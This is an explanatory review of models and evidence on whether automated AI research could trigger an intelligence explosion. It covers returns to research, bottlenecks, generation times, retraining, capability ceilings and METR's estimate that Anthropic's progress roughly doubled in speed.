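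So the compute objection is strong enough that an r of 1.2 or 1.9 isn't by itself evidence for an explosion. Davidson attributes a doubling of research speed to AI labour, but that does little to weaken the objection, because a σ of 0.9 and a σ of 2 imply similar research speeds until labour has grown a great deal.

### Tasks that only people can do

The equations so far assume that AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks. The standard model treats the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

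If AI can't do some research tasks, the people who do them limit how fast the whole project can go, just as the sequential part of a program limits its speedup in Amdahl's law. When every task is essential in fixed proportions, research output can at most double if AI does half the tasks instantly, and rise tenfold if it does 90% of them. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 between tasks, these limits rise to about 6 times and 370 times, because researchers can do more of the tasks that AI speeds up and somewhat less of the others.

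For the loop to sustain itself, AI therefore has to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, and each chip has to do more and more work. Even rapid efficiency gains would leave research limited by the tasks humans still do, and automating those tasks without efficiency gains would spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more work.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks METR uses. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, so if people still did half the work, three doublings would reduce their share to about 3%. Software accounts for a little under half of the growth in horizons, and compute for the rest. After allowing for this, the returns on capability are 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns on efficiency are only 1.07, because the efficiency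 of running models grew only slightly faster than research staff, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 2.4-fold.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that the figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

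The model leaves out experiment compute, so its result applies only if compute for experiments never runs short. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. If the last 3% of research consists of deciding what to work on, longer horizons on well-defined tasks may be weak evidence of when AI will take over that part. The model could also be wrong in the other direction, because it doesn't count the extra benefit from AI with better research judgement than any human.

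*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models research outside software and gets a more favourable result. In its model, progress in one area of research helps the others, and growing output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, a singularity follows within six years. A singularity here is the point at which the equations give infinite output. Since that can't happen in reality, the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Tasks that resist automation don't change the result, as long as AI takes over the other tasks quickly enough.

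Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that three of these loops could sustain the acceleration: about 50% for software alone, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to work are also the slowest, because they depend on new factories and equipment. They could keep progress going after a burst of software research, but they would do little to make it sudden.

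### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop while people are still part of it. They divide it into three links: better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more research improves the software. Multiplying the strengths of the links shows whether the loop can sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort should about double efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research productivity. They calculate that each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

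The gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, about 60% of the rate required for a self-sustaining loop, which would have produced a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

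This estimate could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, partly because speeding up the staff's work doesn't speed up experiments. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But the estimate is an average, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold increase, the recent gain would be 19% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain its acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

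Naam, who doubts that larger teams of agents can solve much harder problems, argues that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain its own acceleration. That equals a gain of 1.5% to 3% per point, close to the lower figures from METR's survey, so his claim is within the range of the evidence but at the pessimistic end. It is weakest as a forecast, because the loop's strength depends on what the next models can do. A model that can take over a whole research project may add far more per point than one that only completes lines of code.

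Some experimental evidence supports Naam's view. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which METR spent increasing amounts on agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR estimated that human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

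One explanation is that agents quickly find the ideas within their ability, after which adding more agents achieves little. A better model can find harder ideas, so the result is better evidence about the value of adding agents than about the value of improving them. The result also comes from a single run on a single task that human experts had already worked on.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company is unlikely to devote so much compute to agents that aren't useful. But this also makes compute for agents a rapidly growing input to research, and if software progress doesn't accelerate to match, the estimate of r will have to come down.

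### Losses and growth spurts

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls the current process "lossy self-improvement". According to METR, he reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Some loss is certain, since agents waste effort on bad ideas and people have to check the agents' work.

Suppose that half of the agents' work is wasted, however good the software gets. This halves k in the equation E = kA, so progress is slower. But if r is above 1, the growth rate still rises with A, so the waste delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

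Losses that grow with the workforce are more serious. Suppose research effort rises only as A^q, where q is less than 1, because agents increasingly duplicate work or wait for people to approve it. The condition for acceleration becomes

q × r > 1

With Chan and colleagues' average values, r is about 1.39, so q has to be above 0.72. This means each doubling of software quality has to raise useful research effort by at least 65%, rather than the full 100%. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, the minimum is 91%, which leaves almost no room for losses. Lambert's objection is therefore decisive if r is only slightly above 1 and much weaker if the higher estimates are right.

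An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of research than at others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. For example, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly stages of training, it can at most halve the cost of the run. Some improvements, such as making fuller use of each chip, also have low ceilings. For a while, data from such a spurt could look just like the start of an explosion.

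The loop could sustain itself without leading to superintelligence. It needs AI that is good at improving AI, which largely means making measurable things run better. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that most of the economy depends on. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term, along with mathematics, software and other work that is easy to check. Progress elsewhere might remain slow unless the automated researchers found a much more efficient way for models to learn.

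## How fast and how far a self-improvement loop could run

Under the equation with Chan and colleagues' values, automated research makes AI progress ten times faster after 17 months, and AI software becomes infinitely good less than two months later. Software can't be infinitely good, so something the equation leaves out must slow progress before then, and how fast and how far the loop runs depends on what that is.

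### Three kinds of growth

The simplest feedback loop is dA/dt = kA, where A is a measure of AI's capability or efficiency and k is a constant. This loop gives exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Ord calls growth super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, and singular if it approaches infinity in a finite time.

Economists usually make the speed of progress proportional to a power of A. Any exponent above 1 then gives singular growth, so these models have no room for growth that is super-exponential but never singular. Ord's main example of such growth is

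dA/dt = A log A

The table compares this equation with two others. In each case A starts at 2, and time is scaled so that A reaches 4 after one year.

| Time | Speed proportional to A | Speed proportional to A log A | Speed proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 years | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 3 years | 16 | 256 | |
| 4 years | 32 | 65,536 | |

The values in the middle column eventually outgrow any exponential but stay finite at every date. AI might grow this way if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose, because there would be more results to build on. Ord thinks this case is fragile, since the effect could easily disappear if ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work.

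If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. When f(A) = A², this integral is finite, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. When f(A) = A log A, the integral grows as log log A, which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity.

Ord uses r for the exponent in the power law, which is 1 + λ − β in the previous section's model. But r is also used for the returns to research effort, which are λ/β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, but their sizes can differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns are 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05. Chan and colleagues' values give about 1.39 for both, because their β is close to 1.

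### Generation time

These equations assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, someone has to build the better system before it can help with the next one. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the loop. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. In AI research, a step can take months.

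Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound

For A to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds have to fit into that time, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. If they do fit, the gains don't have to grow, and adding 1 to A in every round is enough.

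Even if each round of self-improvement is shorter than the last, the rounds may not shorten fast enough to produce a sudden jump. If they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and keep halving, infinitely many fit into two years. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit, and the first thousand rounds take about seven and a half years.

Ord illustrates the first case with a model that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, published in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. The next table adds a minimum of one month per doubling.

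| Time | Computer speed without a floor | With a floor of one month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2× | 2× |
| 3 years | 4× | 4× |
| 3 years 9 months | 16× | 16× |
| 4 years | infinite | 64× |
| 5 years | | about 260,000× |

With a minimum doubling time of one month, growth settles into one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it would not feel gradual to anyone living through it. A six-month minimum would limit growth to fourfold a year, so the length of the minimum matters much more than whether there is one.

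A minimum time per round limits the growth rate only if the gain in each round stays about the same. If every round took a month but the gains were 2×, 4× and then 16×, growth would still be faster than exponential, though it would not become infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks rounds of self-improvement will almost certainly reach a minimum length. In the path that then seems most plausible to Ord, progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each round, settles into a much faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Trammell's limit on parallel research can produce a similar path. If better ways of dividing up research arrive only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, Trammell finds that automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

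Ord's theorem counts against taking the infinities in these models literally, including the singularity that Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches within six years. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden jump to superintelligence, because superintelligence is a finite level that AI could reach before any floor matters. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

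### How long real loops take

AI can improve AI in several ways, with very different generation times. The figures for further training and chip design are rough guesses.

| What AI improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The tools and instructions around a fixed model | seconds or more |
| An existing model, by further training | days to weeks |
| A new model, trained from scratch | three months or more |
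| The design of a chip | months to years |
| The supply of chips, through new factories | four or five years |
| The basic technique for printing circuits on chips | decades |

The fastest loops are also the first to stop producing gains. An agent can rewrite its own instructions hundreds of times a day, but the model stays the same, and Ord thinks such a loop is very unlikely to take off unless the model changes too. Further training does change the model. Chan and colleagues suggest it as a way to avoid long training runs, since developers could keep improving one model instead of starting again, but they say it is unclear how far this can go.

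Self-improvement loops that include hardware could run further. Forethought estimates that the returns to research on chip technology have been about 5, or 3 counting only researchers' work. It doubles the 3 to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, then lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements will be gone. That is well above the threshold of 1, although some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits.

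Forethought's model adds together the returns of separate loops. If software had returns of 0.7 and chip technology 0.6, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could. Forethought therefore puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% when AI and robots also build the chips. But an acceleration that depended on hardware would happen over years, because new chips would have to be made first.

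### Whether retraining blocks an explosion

If each generation of AI needs a new training run of three months, it might seem that progress could never go faster than that.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that developers can shorten training runs as algorithms improve. When a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, they can either use the same amount as before to train a better model, or train an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's central guess is that software has to double in quality about five times before research goes twice as fast. Developers would then use a sixth doubling to halve the length of training, so the whole cycle would take half as long. The need to retrain would therefore make acceleration take about 20% longer, but wouldn't stop it.

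The delay is greater when acceleration is faster. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace doubles after software has doubled only about 2.6 times. If one more doubling were needed, for a total of 3.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

Forethought also built a simple simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the training compute goes to finding better algorithms, and the other half continues to train the AI. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the simulation.

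| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If automation arrives suddenly, retraining makes the intelligence explosion two to three and a half times as long. The delay is much larger than under gradual automation, which would give developers time to shorten their training runs beforehand. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs already take only about a month or developers get large gains without retraining.

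The simulation may understate the problem because it adds to the AI's existing training, while a truly new architecture would have to be trained from scratch. The argument also assumes that halving the computation in a training run halves the time it takes. But training steps have to happen in order, so a better algorithm that reduces the computation in each step but not the number of steps may not make the run much shorter.

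Ord's floor applies here. Cutting a 100-day training run to a month takes a little over a threefold gain in efficiency, and cutting it to a day takes a hundredfold gain. The time needed for retraining is unlikely to prevent an acceleration, but it could well limit how fast the loop can run.

### Three or ten years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated how large a software explosion might be in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody slows the research for safety or legal reasons.

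The unit is a year of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. Since only software improves in the simulation, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at that pace.

They drew random values for four quantities, all of them uncertain:

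| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× to 32× | 8× |
| Returns to research effort | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of progress took place within one year, and in 18% of them, at least ten years did. Forethought rounds these figures to 60% and 20% and says the exact numbers deserve little trust.

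The initial speed-up seems to account for most of this. The simulation gives equal chances to initial speed-ups of 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32 times. The outcome is easy to calculate for the case where software progress stays at its initial speed, with no further feedback and no ceiling.

| Outcome | Constant speed | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in a year | 60% | 57% |
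| 10 years in a year | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in four months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 0% | 12% |

The feedback loop barely changes the one-year odds, because the runs that speed up roughly balance the ones that slow down. So most of the dispute over a 60% chance is about whether automation would initially make software research more than six times as fast. The loop matters much more for the chance of a jump within four months.

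The evidence for the initial speed-up is limited. Five AI researchers guessed, on average, that AI progress as a whole would speed up fivefold, which means about tenfold for software alone. A simple formula gives 15× by multiplying 2.8× from having 30 times as many researchers by 5.5× from thinking 30 times as fast. Speed helps more because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate, 8×, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

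The formula assumes that extra research labour can always partly make up for scarce compute. If it can't, both the initial speed-up and the later acceleration would be smaller. The estimate of returns to research effort is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision, raised it to 4 to include capability gains and improvements from later stages of training, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because compute would stop growing. Forethought has since suggested that fixed training compute might halve the returns, and that this "could very plausibly block" a software explosion.

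Adding retraining to the simulation affects the results less, changing none of the probabilities by more than two percentage points. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over the research completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% in this version, though it also uses more favourable values for the returns and the limits.

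### Where the ceiling might be

Acceleration has to end as software approaches the best that anyone could write for the available chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate this limit in two steps, using how much computation it takes to train a system of a given ability.

They assume that the AI at the start of the explosion takes 10²⁸ operations to train, about 20 times as many as the largest known run. A person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would then make training 10,000 times more efficient, and they allow for anything from a hundred to a million times.

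Davidson and Houlden next list ways to do better than the brain. People spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their profession, which may waste a factor of 3 to 10. Better teaching material might save a factor of 3 to 300. Brain cells can use only nearby signals to adjust their connections, and relaxing physical constraints like this one might bring a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplied together with several other items, these factors give a total of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. They lower the top figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Together, the two steps leave room for a 10⁶- to 10¹⁶-fold improvement.

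The largest item is also the least convincing. By the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, the brain has far too many connections for the data it receives, and a smaller network with more data could do as well with about 1/30,000 of the computation. Taken literally, this means that a brain with about 500 million connections, 1/200,000 of the human number, could match a person after learning for roughly 300 years. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different scaling law, so their range for this item runs from 10 to 100,000.

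A lower limit would hardly affect the chance of three years' worth of progress, since even the lowest limit in the simulation leaves room for six. It would greatly reduce the chance of ten years' worth, which is impossible if the limit is closer than that. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the returns to research fall steadily to zero as software nears the limit. Returns that start at 1.2 drop below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, so in the middle case progress starts to slow after less than two years' worth of gains. If the returns instead held up until close to the limit, the explosion would be much larger.

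Ord adds that an explosion could stall long before it reached the limits of software. The design of the first self-improving system might limit how far it can improve, the system might become too complex to improve further, or it might lack training data for important skills. Explosions that start from different systems could therefore end at very different levels.

### Whether it would reach superintelligence

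AI took three years to advance from GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to reach the reasoning model o3. In a self-improvement loop, a similar advance would start from AI that already matches top experts at AI research. Davidson and Houlden expect the resulting AI to be significantly superhuman in many broad fields.

They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, would do. A company with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers would then have 30 million, each thinking four times as fast as before. The gap in ability between each of them and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. If the AI's lead grows evenly with each year of progress, it would be 1.5 times the gap between the human experts after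 three years of progress and five times that gap after ten.

On these figures, three years of progress would probably produce superintelligence in AI research, mathematics and programming, but might not be enough to produce it across nearly all fields. Ten years seems enough for any subject that AI can learn inside a data centre. These estimates assume that capability will keep rising with effective compute as it has so far, an assumption that is least certain in fields where answers are hard to check. Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kind of system good at those fields.

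Other measures have the same problem. An infinite time horizon would mean only that an agent never fails at the kinds of task tested, however long they are. The agent could still learn slowly or lack original ideas. And faster thinking would do little to shorten the experiments that fields such as medicine depend on.

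## What would tell an explosion from steady progress, and what has been measured

The efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every 4.5 months. Under steady exponential progress, that interval stays the same even as AI does more of the research, because the extra help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Under faster but bounded progress, automation cuts the interval to, say, two months but no further, because training runs, experiment compute or the tasks that only people can do limit the pace. In an explosion, the interval keeps shrinking for long enough to fit years of progress into months.

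| Observable | Steady exponential | Faster but bounded | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double | stays near 4.5 months | falls, for example to 2 months, then stops falling | keeps falling: 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 |
| Progress with compute held fixed | no faster than before | speeds up, then holds steady or slows | speeds up with each generation |
| Share of research done without human help | can rise a long way with no change of pace | may stop short of 100%, or reach it with little further gain | approaches 100% while the pace is still rising |
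| Research output per unit of experiment compute | grows at the old rate | one large gain, then slower growth | grows faster and faster |
| Capability gap between internal and released models | roughly constant | widens, then settles | keeps widening unless companies release sooner |

Measuring progress at fixed compute is the most direct test of an explosion driven by software alone, because such an explosion needs no extra chips. The share of research that AI does without human help is a poor guide by itself, because if the returns to research effort are exactly 1, progress stays steady even when AI does all the work.

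If the delay before release stays the same, faster progress widens the gap between a company's internal and released models. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. Anthropic's models improved by 15.5 points a year on a capabilities index until late 2025. At that rate, the released model would be about four points behind the internal one. At twice that rate, it would be about eight points behind.

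Outsiders can see little of the evidence that would tell an explosion from steady progress. They can test released models and plot the scores, but the scores reflect both better software and more compute. Only the companies know how much compute they used for each model, what their experiments cost and when their staff began using unreleased models.

Code counts and benchmark scores can't establish whether AI progress is speeding up. Code is one input to research, and a company can write much more of it without learning anything new. Benchmark scores measure results, but an index has no natural unit. Suppose each year's model can solve one more class of problem than the last. An index that puts the classes at 10, 20, 30 and 50 points makes the final year look twice as fast as the others, while an index that spaces them evenly shows a constant pace.

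### Why the early months look alike

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. This table compares that path with a steady doubling every 4.5 months.

| Months elapsed | Doublings in an explosion | Doublings on the steady trend | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 1.0 | none |
| 7.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2× |
| 12.5 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.3× |
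| 15.1 | 6 | 3.4 | 6× |
| 16.0 | 7 | 3.6 | 11× |
| 16.7 | 8 | 3.7 | 20× |

After a year, the explosion is ahead of steady progress by a factor of only about 2.3. Current estimates of software progress are much less precise than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. The explosion's lead doesn't grow that large until month 16, when the next doubling takes only 20 days.

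Using the same method at two dates cancels some of the error. Estimates that are always three times too high still give the right growth rate. But the method rarely stays the same for long, because researchers replace benchmarks that have become too easy and companies release models at irregular intervals.

It is even harder to tell an explosion from a speed-up that has already levelled off. Suppose an index rises by 30 points in a year, about twice its old rate. If the pace doubled at the start of the year and then stayed constant, the index rises 15 points in each half. If the pace is still climbing, and doubles again by the end of the year, the index rises about 12.4 points in the first half and 17.6 in the second. The gap between those halves is about five points, less than the eight-point step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, so a single unusually large model could create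 or hide it.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. The combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If two companies start with revenues of 9 and 1 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold, 5.1-fold and 6.6-fold in successive years, though each company's growth rate stays the same. An average over all AI developers could mislead in the same way.

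### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

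According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not test the unreleased models itself, but it saw their scores and the dates when most employees could first use them. Those dates are useful because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it.

The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

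The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is larger. The estimate also depends on how the points on the index are spaced. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

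Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They based this on other evidence as well as the index, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors had a larger role in late 2025.

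Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since competitors could use a list of which methods worked. But outsiders would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to distinguish gains from software from gains with other causes.

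Mowshowitz notes that without the unreleased models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in its rate. Results from newer internal models have since raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made a one-time jump less likely. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

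If METR is right, Anthropic's progress on tasks with clear answers no longer follows its old trend. But an average for the year after October 2025 can't show whether the pace is still rising, because a permanent doubling of the pace would produce the same number as the first year of an explosion. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which leaves both possibilities open.

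### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR's 80% is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and now they try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this is different from the compute for testing ideas. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, a company has good reason to give them several times as many chips, since otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

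software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. Labour contributes a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9, so on a logarithmic scale 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute.

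The split depends on how much compute Anthropic added, which is not public. Chips are scarce, and taking them from customers is expensive. By the formula, labour would account for 80% of the combined gain if the company had made less than a third of the full adjustment. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a leading company would adjust so little in a year. Some of the interviews support this view. In *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), *Barlark*, a website with machine-written articles, quotes one researcher who felt held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

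Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so it would be fair to credit AI with the whole gain. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for judging a software explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. In the example, the speed-up with fixed compute would be 2.1 times, and repeating the other half of the gain would require more chips.

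Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from METR's result how much AI must be helping the researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. It has to improve three times as fast if half of past progress came from software, and 2.5 times as fast if two-thirds did. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures.

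Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. If compute stays on its old trend, labour has to become four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. The faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement, and she settles on about ten times, as if researchers lived through ten days for each day outside.

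This figure depends on research compute having stayed on trend, which Tadepalli disputes. If software improves 2.5 times as fast, labour and compute together have to rise by a factor of 6.25 above trend. If Anthropic had given its researchers twice as much compute as the trend implied, labour would need to be only about three times as productive, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

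Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if each new model adds at least as much to research as the last and experiments keep up. The twofold speed-up so far doesn't establish either condition. The extrapolation is still worth taking seriously, because the table of doublings shows that the first year of an explosion can look ordinary.

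### The case that no acceleration shows

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) set out a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement in September, six weeks before METR published its assessment. A sceptic could point out that the public record at that time was consistent with a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, adds that the jump might be temporary if it came from Mythos Preview's size.

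The same essay raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones. Naam tried to correct for this by having a Claude model convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. This conversion adds its own errors, but the concern is reasonable because METR's headline figure also uses Anthropic's version of the index.

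The case is weaker now than it was in September. The newer internal models fit a change of rate better than a single step, and so do the text-prediction errors of OpenAI's models, though part of the improvement in those errors may have been catching up. But outsiders can't test the internal models. METR's estimate of 1.4 with all developers included is also close enough to 1 that a modest change in method could remove most of the acceleration.

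Naam's objection is stronger as an argument about the size of the speedup. Even if progress has doubled in speed, three years of progress would still take a year and a half, while an explosion in the sense used here would compress years into months.

### Code, surveys and trials

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

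Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, works out what the figure might mean for research. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent half their time on code and half on everything else, that AI helps only with the code, and that each kind of work can partly replace the other. Research value per person is then

(code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. The gain would be smaller if the extra lines are worth less than the old ones. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for their tasks as they did without it. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the researcher is only 2.1 times as productive. The extra lines may also be worth less because people use AI to write things they would not have bothered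 to write by hand.

More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and no extra compute, making each researcher 2.1 to 2.8 times as productive would make research as a whole only 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. The amount of code can therefore grow eightfold while the pace of research less than doubles. Kwa still thinks AI probably makes each researcher more than twice as productive, partly because it may help with work other than code. Others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

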